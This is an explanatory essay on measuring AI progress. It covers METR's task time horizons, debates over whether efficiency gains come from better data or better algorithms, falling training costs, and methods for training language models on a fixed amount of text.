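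METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the time people take, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR originally found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Its Time Horizon 1.1 update (METR, 2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Several later estimates are closer to four months. A tenfold rise takes under ten months if the doubling time is 89 days, and a little over thirteen if it is four months.

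In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data don't show at what task length its success rate drops to half.

METR released a further update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse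 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

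But a tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tasks also differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, and that they are falling further behind the forecasts.

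Longer horizons also come from extra compute and data, and from letting models work longer on each task. The Rosetta Stone study gives a rough way to estimate the contribution of extra training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons well, and that a year's progress of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long. They estimate that capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed the same. By the same conversion, the horizon would have grown about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months instead of every four. Their range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the horizon could have grown between 1.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

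A separate METR investigation gives some evidence that progress from sources other than compute has sped up at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

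METR's figure would fit a faster fall in the compute needed for a given score, but it measures a change in the growth of capability and can't be converted directly into a compute saving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

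## Better algorithms or better data: swapping model recipes and datasets

When a newer language model matches an older one with less compute, its developers may have improved the learning method or trained it on better text. Most estimates of algorithmic progress count both. The difference matters because developers can apply a better method to any text, while a better dataset mainly helps with tasks that resemble its contents.

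### The argument that most progress comes from data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a large part of this remainder comes from data, which forecasters should count separately from algorithms.

His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which were more plentiful and much closer to the benchmark tasks. Training on more text also takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that changes in network design contributed little to the improvement.

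Millidge likens the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam since birth will outscore an equally able child who has never seen one. Llama 2 was trained on largely unsorted web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions. Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

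He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which he counts as a major algorithmic advance even though it depends heavily on data. In 2025 he also thought that algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had in the previous few years. He acknowledges that he is relying on experience in the field and presents no detailed evidence. A model of GPT-4's size trained on text of GPT-3's quality would show how much the data mattered, but probably no company has ever trained one. He therefore proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, to see where the gains come from.

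### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, researchers published an experiment very close to this proposal. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, the starting values of the parameters, the rule for updating the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

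The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, is far larger. Its makers filtered scrapes of the whole web with a program trained to predict which text will improve a model.

The researchers trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and used budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to see how scores rose with compute. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best sizes would be roughly 30 million to 290 million parameters, trained on 0.6 to 5.8 billion tokens. Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser and the same passage length, so the results exclude any progress in tokenisers or passage length.

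The researchers compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would favour whichever dataset most resembled that text. They took the score that an older recipe or dataset reached with a given amount of compute, then found the least compute the newer one needed to match it.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute saving | Saving per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
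|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 10.7 years |
| Dataset | 12× | 1.51× | 5.6 years |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 5.1 years |

The saving from better datasets was more than three times as large as the saving from better recipes. The total in the last row comes from compounding the yearly rate that the researchers report for both changes together. It is well below the 44× that multiplying the two separate savings would give.

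This complicates the researchers' conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base it on the finding that adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But gains that add up in test scores need not multiply into compute savings, and here the combined saving is smaller than the product of the separate ones. If both separate savings are measured from the 2019 baseline, a developer who already had the 2025 dataset would have saved only about another 1.25× by adopting the 2025 recipe. In that case, as with image classifiers, how much of the saving is attributed to each change depends on which comes first.

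Two results went against the trend. The Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that such material does little to prepare a model for general questions in ordinary English. This explanation fits Millidge's argument, since it implies that how good a dataset is depends on the test. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it had a lower loss on educational web pages. Benchmark noise may be the reason.

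### What a small experiment can miss

The largest budget in the experiment was about a millionth of the compute used for the largest models of 2023. The researchers expect data quality to matter less for big models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can still learn from good text mixed with a lot of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times gives worse results than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's recipe would suggest for their size, so they would have to start repeating filtered text sooner.

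Better model recipes may matter more at larger scales. The researchers warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it made larger training runs possible. As networks grow, the error signals that guide training can explode or vanish, and changing where a network normalises its numbers helps prevent this. Memory can also run out, and FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute attention, helps reduce how much is needed. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of this benefit, because small models train without trouble anyway.

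The combined rate of 1.57× a year is much slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly 3×. Savings that appear only at scale could explain part of the gap, as could the choice of recipes, datasets and benchmarks. Different data would probably help most on a coding test, for example. The reported error range for the combined rate is only 1.49× to 1.65×, but the researchers think the real uncertainty about recipes is greater, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. They also left out post-training, synthetic data and text written by paid experts. The experiment is good evidence that public datasets improved small models' test scores more than public recipes did, but it is much weaker evidence about the leading companies' models.

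### Objections to the data argument

Some readers of Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* accepted his account but doubted that it changed much. One LessWrong commenter replied that data progress "still counts". If better text lowers the compute needed for a given capability, the reduction is the same whether forecasters call it algorithmic progress or data progress.

Millidge took the need for so much expert-made data as a sign that current systems lack the core of human-like learning, and moved his expectations for general AI somewhat later. Another commenter offered a more optimistic hypothesis, in which the data pipeline itself could drive progress. Companies find an economically valuable skill that their models lack, build data and practice environments for it, add them to the next training run and start again. This might automate most jobs within about a decade,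 even if the models stayed far less efficient than a human brain. The commenter added that models also generalise to some extent, giving the example of Anthropic's Claude, which was getting better at Pokémon without having trained on it, as far as the commenter knew. The commenter wasn't sure which hypothesis was closer to the truth, and wanted to know what it would cost to do for every major occupation what has been done for maths and coding.

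A third objection is that tests on small models may understate the gains from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues found small gains in their component ablations, which used a model with 3.6 million parameters. A commenter replied that nanoGPT, a public project to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, had gained about 10× from much the same changes. That suggests the gains grow with scale. But contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun compete on training time, and one of them cut it by 9% by updating a software library, so part of the speed-up doesn't come from using fewer operations.

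The person who started the discussion had first cited those ablations in support of Millidge, but another reader drew almost the opposite conclusion. An earlier version of the ablation paper accounted for all but a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, which seemed to leave little for better data to explain. A co-author rejected both readings. The team had measured loss, while Millidge was writing about test scores, and nobody understands well how the two are related. The team didn't claim that better data explained the remaining factor or the wider improvement in capabilities. Studies that measure loss, including the one behind the eight-month halving time, therefore don't test Millidge's argument.

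Ho's essay for Epoch AI agrees with Millidge, with reservations. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, his best guess, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, and the modest differences in design can't easily explain a gain that large. He thinks better data could explain much of it, and he notes that capabilities rose over the past year even though training compute hardly grew. But some studies excluded models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that better data fully explains the gain.

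### Amodei's estimate and the problem of double-counting

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes innovations as "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, for example, a company can reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, most around 1.2×, some around 2× and a few around 10×.

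Amodei mentions a 2020 paper from his team that put algorithmic progress at 1.68× a year. This equals a 16-month halving time, the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. He thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and says the older figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware". He guesses, without giving a calculation, that the current rate is about 4× a year, which would mean a tenfold gain every 20 months.

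Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that Amodei's figure of 4× a year is far too high an estimate of the gains from better algorithms. Over seven years, it would compound to about 16,000×. Even allowing for slower progress early on, Byrnes takes Amodei to be claiming at least 3,000×, and he can't find inventions that would together produce that gain.

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the switch to Chinchilla's recipe, have given a gain of less than 10×. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× for the other components in the ablation study, and about 2× for newer tricks that the study didn't cover. The product is 9×. Spread over the whole period, that is about 30% a year, a rate that would take more than eight years to produce a tenfold gain. He leaves out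 better data, methods that let models handle long texts, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. He considers all three important but doesn't put a general number on any of them.

Byrnes suspects that much of Amodei's figure comes from engineering work that other people would count as growth in compute. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It doubles the number of chips, but communication between them becomes a bottleneck and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then fix the problem and get back to 60%. The company now does twice as much computation, but if it credits the engineers with a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the chips as a 2× gain, it will report a threefold improvement. Adapting training to a new chip that works with less precise numbers can cause the same double counting, because the chip's higher speed already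 appears in the hardware statistics.

In one reply to Byrnes, a commenter reported that utilisation in five published training efforts between 2019 and 2025 stayed between 30% and 55%. Engineers seem to have spent most of their effort keeping large clusters from becoming less efficient, so this work can't have produced a steadily growing multiplier. The commenter says Claude wrote most of the reply, with many human corrections, so the figures deserve some caution.

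The same reply argued that Byrnes had underestimated better methods. It listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the ablation study hadn't tested, and claimed that one of them, an update rule called Muon, saved about 2×. One of the study's researchers answered that these techniques were outside its scope, because it covered progress only up to mid-2023. Byrnes originally put the total at 3× to 5×, then raised it to under 10× after comments like these.

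The commenter also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as evidence of a large gain from better methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Determining which explanation is right would require training each recipe on the other's data.

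Other commenters objected to how Byrnes sorts the gains. One argued that synthetic data belong with algorithms, because producing better synthetic data takes a better algorithm. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated all its training games by playing against itself, and most people would call that an algorithmic advance. Byrnes replied that he didn't mean to play down the gains he had put in other categories. Synthetic data do make it hard to separate methods from data, but the objection doesn't apply to filtered web text, which people wrote and the developer only selects.

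Another reply was that Amodei gave 4× as today's rate and never claimed it for the last seven years. His wording supports this, since he describes it as the normal trend and gives cost decreases in 2023 and 2024 as examples. He also calls it a fall in the "cost curve" and says new generations of hardware shift that curve in the same way as new ideas, so the most natural reading is that his 4× includes some cheaper hardware. If hardware gets 1.3× cheaper each year, about 3× remains for methods, data and engineering together. The double-counting then comes mainly from other people who treat the 4× as a measure of algorithms alone and multiply it by a separate figure for hardware. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, remains unsure what Amodei meant.

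### GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the price

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains *nanochat*, a compact program for training language models from scratch. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy calculates that OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, *nanochat* beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The training took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, which is tenfold every two and a half years.

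Byrnes suggests how this total might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Epoch AI's general trend of 30% more computation per dollar each year |
| Better learning methods | 5× | Guess |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better training data | 8× | Guess |

Only the 600× comes from *nanochat* itself, and it relies on rental prices. The hardware factor comes from measurements of other chips. Byrnes chose the last three numbers to fit the remaining 100×, as a check that his account was plausible, so a quite different split would fit equally well.

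If his guesses are right, only better methods and data reduced the compute needed, by 40× in total. That is 1.7× a year, or tenfold in 4.4 years. Better learning methods alone would take ten years to give a tenfold saving.

The recipe-and-dataset experiment, published seven months later, gives these guesses some support. Its separate savings of 3.7× for recipes and 12× for datasets are close to Byrnes's 5× and 8×. But its combined saving was only about 15×, well below the 40× that Byrnes's guesses imply. If the combined saving in *nanochat* were also 15×, software tuning and other causes would have to account for nearly 7× instead of 2.5×. The two cases differ in their tests and methods, though, and *nanochat* uses Muon.

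The project's later records include a direct measurement of the effect of changing the data. In February 2026, two changes to the training settings cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut it to 2.02 hours, making training 1.37 times as fast. The new dataset saved more time than the two settings changes combined. The saving may be slightly overstated, because the ClimbMix model finished with a CORE score of 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565, while the previous record holder had reached 0.2602. The two-hour run cost about $48, so the price has fallen roughly 900-fold since 2019.

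### Why better text isn't a better learner

Better data can reduce the number of tokens a model needs, which looks like an improvement in sample efficiency. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, training compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. The 12× reduction in compute from newer datasets would then mean training a model with about 3.5 times fewer parameters on about 3.5 times fewer tokens.

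But the researchers measured this saving by training the same recipe on different text, so it can't show that the learner became better at learning from a given text. Only the 3.7× from newer recipes reflects a change in the learner. By the same arithmetic, it corresponds to about 1.9 times fewer tokens over six years, again with a smaller model. Even this is only a rough guide to sample efficiency, because the researchers minimised compute and didn't test how little text each recipe needed.

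Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Much of the past saving has been in compute but not in data. Ultra-FineWeb let a model learn from fewer tokens, but its developers collected more data, because they needed scrapes of the whole web from which to select good text. The usual compute figures also leave out the work of building and running the filters.

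This kind of progress helps little where text is scarce. Someone training a model on a language with only a few thousand published books can't expect to gain by discarding nine-tenths of them. To do better, they need a method that learns more from the same books.

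## Pretraining on a fixed amount of text

Researchers can test sample efficiency directly by training language models on a fixed amount of text while increasing compute. The loss can then fall only if the method gets more out of each token. The motive is partly practical. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

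### Reading the same text several times

Most large language models before 2023 read their training text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured what a developer loses by repeating it. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over portions of a web dataset.

In one comparison, researchers trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on one pass through 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Both runs used the same compute. The second used about a quarter as much distinct text, but its loss was only 0.5% higher.

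To describe how repetition loses its value, Muennighoff and colleagues converted repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they fitted to their runs and found to be about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes over fresh text |
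|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The first few repeats of a text help a model nearly as much as the same amount of new text. The gains fade after about 16 passes, and no amount of repetition can do better than a single pass over 16 times as much new text.

When text is very scarce, using far more compute than usual can produce a much better model. For 100 million tokens, roughly what remains of the available web text in Basque or Slovenian after filtering, the standard Chinchilla recipe suggests a model with about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the text, which took thousands of times as much compute and more than halved the loss. They also found that the benefit of adding parameters shrinks faster than the benefit of adding passes. In a larger test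 with 25 billion tokens, they reached a lower loss on the same compute by training a model with 27% fewer parameters than the recipe suggests for more passes.

The formula implies that more passes over the same text never make a model worse. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In the 2023 study, the loss of some models rose partway through training, including some that made 44 passes. Kim and colleagues point out that the study left most such runs out when fitting the formula. The table therefore shows what repetition can achieve if a developer can prevent overfitting.

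### How much data a larger model can save

A larger model also needs less text to reach the same loss, as the worked example with the corrected Chinchilla constants showed. The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β implies a limit to this saving.

Start from a model that has the best balance of parameters N and tokens D for its compute. Because compute is proportional to N × D, using 1% more parameters means using about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower A/N^α by about α per cent of its value, and the missing tokens raise B/D^β by about β per cent of its value. At the best balance these two effects cancel, so

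α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The loss above the unavoidable minimum E is the sum of the two terms, and it therefore equals (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can rise to fill the whole of that excess. If D∞ is the number of tokens that then gives the same loss,

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and so the saving in data is

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

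The result depends only on the two exponents, not on A, B or the size of the original model. Hoffmann and colleagues published one pair of exponents, and Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted a third pair to its own training runs on a different dataset.

| Exponents from | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
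|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1× |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5× |

The three estimates agree more closely than one should expect, given how much their exponents differ. The ends of Qin and colleagues' 95% intervals give limits on the data saving from about 6× to 13×. Still, on all three central estimates, a developer with infinite compute who only enlarged the model would save less than a factor of ten in data, and could do so only once.

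Most of that saving is also impractical to achieve. In the earlier example of a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, even reducing the data fivefold, to 16 billion tokens, would take about 300 billion parameters and 15 times the original compute.

The derivation assumes that the model reads its text once, that the exponents stay the same however large the model becomes, and that it never overfits. The scaling law also adds separate terms for model size and data, so a shortage of text raises the loss of a large model by exactly as much as that of a small one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which model size and data interact. On one large public set of training runs, its errors in extrapolating to larger models were about a third as large as the additive law's, although the two did about equally well on the farthest extrapolations. If size and data interact, the formula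 for the limit changes, and 8.5× is better read as a rough guide than a ceiling.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues tried to find the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach on 200 million tokens of web text. They began with what they call the standard recipe, which is to repeat the data and use larger models. They still ran into overfitting, even after tuning the number of passes for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so the infinitely large model in the previous calculation would not have helped them.

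Their first remedy was stronger regularisation, a general name for methods that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so that only values which the examples keep reinforcing stay large. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a habit inherited from GPT-3. For the two largest models the best setting was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and passes all tuned together, larger models were better at every size tested. The loss fitted the curve

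L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. Kim and colleagues take the constant, 3.43, as the loss that an infinitely large model would reach.

They then trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than 3.43. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that text often contains several clues to the next word, any of which would be enough. A single network tends to learn one of these clues, and separately trained networks learn different ones. The paper's tuning results fit this explanation, because the best ensembles used models that were trained for more passes with less weight decay and so were each somewhat overfitted.

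To turn these losses into data savings, Kim and colleagues trained models with the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and used the results to estimate how much text that recipe would have needed to match each new one.

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Loss | Saving at the predicted limit | Saving by the best model they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
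| Strong regularisation | 3.43 (predicted limit) | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Regularisation and ensembles | 3.17 (predicted limit) | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The well-known figure of 5.17× is an estimate for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, which nobody has built. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five models at each of four sizes, then fitted another curve through the limits of those four curves. The final curve has three free constants and only four points to fit, so its limit is uncertain. The figure of 3.75× is a safer basis for comparison because it was measured, using an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. For both figures, the amount of text the standard recipe needs to match the ensemble (750 million to about a billion tokens) is within the range Kim and colleagues tested, so that side of the comparison needs no extrapolation.

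Training the five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each made 16 passes over the text, the number given by Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles at that size. Chinchilla's recipe would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on the same text, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. This comparison leaves out the compute used to search for good settings.

Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with the three larger amounts of text and found savings of about 5× at each. The fitted curves for all the recipes fall at nearly the same rate, which implies a constant saving at any scale. But the largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times less than leading developers use, and Kim and colleagues expect the fits to be noisy.

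### Keeping the gain in a smaller model

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this with distillation. They trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, had it generate a large amount of text without any prompt, and trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and real text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the best single model's was 3.57, and the new model's was 3.36. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the computation to run.

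More surprisingly, distillation also worked without an ensemble. A 300-million-parameter model trained partly on the output of another model of the same size clearly outperformed this teacher and roughly matched the predicted limit of 3.43. Other researchers had found that models trained on generated text degrade, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture with preventing this. The teacher was trained on only the same 200 million tokens, so its output added no outside information.

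The models with lower losses also had higher test scores. The best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by an average of 9 percentage points on three easy question-answering benchmarks. Kim and colleagues did not use these benchmarks until they had chosen their recipes.

### The 17.5-fold saving on mathematics

Kim and colleagues' largest figure comes from a different experiment, in which they continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had already pretrained, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three sets of maths problems. A single model trained on the full collection with an earlier study's settings averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe the difference in the amount of text as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

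| Training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
| Earlier study's settings | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |

A batch is the group of examples the program processes before each update. Making batches smaller accounts for nearly 4 of the 10 points gained over the earlier settings, and it requires no extra compute or new ideas. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get the same tuning, so part of the 17.5× saving is due to how poorly the earlier settings suited the task. A tuned run on the full collection would probably score higher, which would reduce the saving. Strong weight decay, which was important in training from scratch, didn't help here.

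The comparison is also weak evidence about learning mathematics from scratch, because Llama 3.2 had been trained on an enormous amount of text before the experiment added the 4 billion tokens.

### A contest with 100 million tokens

The NanoGPT Slowrun is a public contest about the same question. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a web dataset, with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name plays on the nanoGPT speedrun, and the rules are meant to allow methods that a race against the clock would rule out.

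*q0* (2026), which describes an entry in this setting, explains how the contest converts a loss into a data saving. The organisers' reference curve comes from training *nanochat* models of three sizes on increasing amounts of text and keeping the best loss at each amount.

| Tokens used by the reference models | Best loss | Score for matching it with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.73 | 1× |
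| 200 million | 3.88 | 2× |
| 400 million | 3.37 | 4× |
| 1 billion | 3.05 | 10× |
| 1.4 billion | 2.97 | 14× |
| 1.8 billion | 2.91 | 18× |

An entry's score is the number of tokens at which the curve reaches the entry's loss, divided by 100 million. In March 2026, a few weeks into the contest, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a score of 10×. The entry was an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, or 180 parameters for every token of training text. Chinchilla's recipe would use one parameter for every 20 tokens. By June, *q0* was reporting further gains from a starting score of 10×.

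The contest's 10× saving is about twice Kim and colleagues', but it was measured against a different baseline. Kim and colleagues compared their recipes with one that already repeated its text and had well-tuned settings. If the contest's reference models were trained on their text only once, as *nanochat* models normally are, then a good part of the 10× comes from repetition. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 16 passes over 100 million tokens would be about as useful as a billion fresh tokens if the model didn't overfit.

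The score is also much more sensitive to loss at the top of its range than at the bottom. Going from 1× to 4× takes a drop in loss of 1.37, while going from 10× to 18× takes a drop of only 0.13, so a modest improvement in the model can look like a large jump in data efficiency.

### When repetition stops helping

Muennighoff and colleagues used one constant, R*, for every model. Qin and colleagues' law, published in July 2026, lets it vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added up to 120 billion more tokens by repeating or paraphrasing the originals. Their formula for the loss is

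L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the fresh text and D′ the extra text made from it. η is the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one, and runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). Without extra text, the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law, and with unlimited extra text it gives the lowest loss a model of that size can reach on that corpus. It therefore covers both compute-limited and data-limited training.

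η falls as the extra text piles up, following the same exponential curve as in the 2023 study. What differs is that the ceiling R* now shrinks as the model gets larger and as it has more fresh text per parameter:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, both fitted exponents are close to −0.4. Putting the central estimates into the formula gives the most that endless repetition can add, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter:

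| Parameters | Extra text that repetition can be worth |
|---|---|
| 30 million | about 14 times the original |
| 600 million | about 4 times the original |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | about 2 times the original |

So small models can gain almost as much from repetition as Muennighoff and colleagues estimated, but larger models gain much less. Using a constant ceiling made predictions about 40% less accurate for runs left out of the fit. If the law holds at large scale, the savings from larger models and from repetition can't simply be multiplied, because enlarging the model uses up much of the gain that repetition could have added.

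The law may not hold so far out. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that read its text four times, Qin and colleagues' constants imply a loss about 2% above that of the model with fresh text, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured a gap of 0.5%. The two studies used different text, so the mismatch doesn't refute the law, but it suggests the law may be too pessimistic about large models. Qin and colleagues also tried weight decay only up to 1.6, half of what worked best for Kim and colleagues' larger models. Too little regularisation would make repeated text appear to stop helping sooner than it has to.

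### Rewriting the corpus

A developer can have another model rewrite a page instead of training on the same page again. Qin and colleagues made up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in formats such as question-and-answer pairs and tables. Paraphrasing beat repetition for small models with little text. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, it was clearly better for models up to about 50 million parameters and clearly worse from about 190 million. By extrapolation, they expect it not to help models with 7 billion parameters or more that have plenty of text.

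*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports better results with a larger model. Its method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to produce text that suits the model being trained. At 1.1 billion parameters, this raised benchmark scores by 4.1 percentage points over plain repetition, and 3.7 points of the gain remained after fine-tuning on example tasks. Training the rewriter and generating the text took 19% of the total computing time. Tailoring the rewriter may explain why these results differ from those of Qin and colleagues, who used an off-the-shelf model.

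Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further than paraphrase. According to Qin and colleagues, a model learns how documents in the corpus relate to one another, then writes new documents that continue from existing ones in varied ways.

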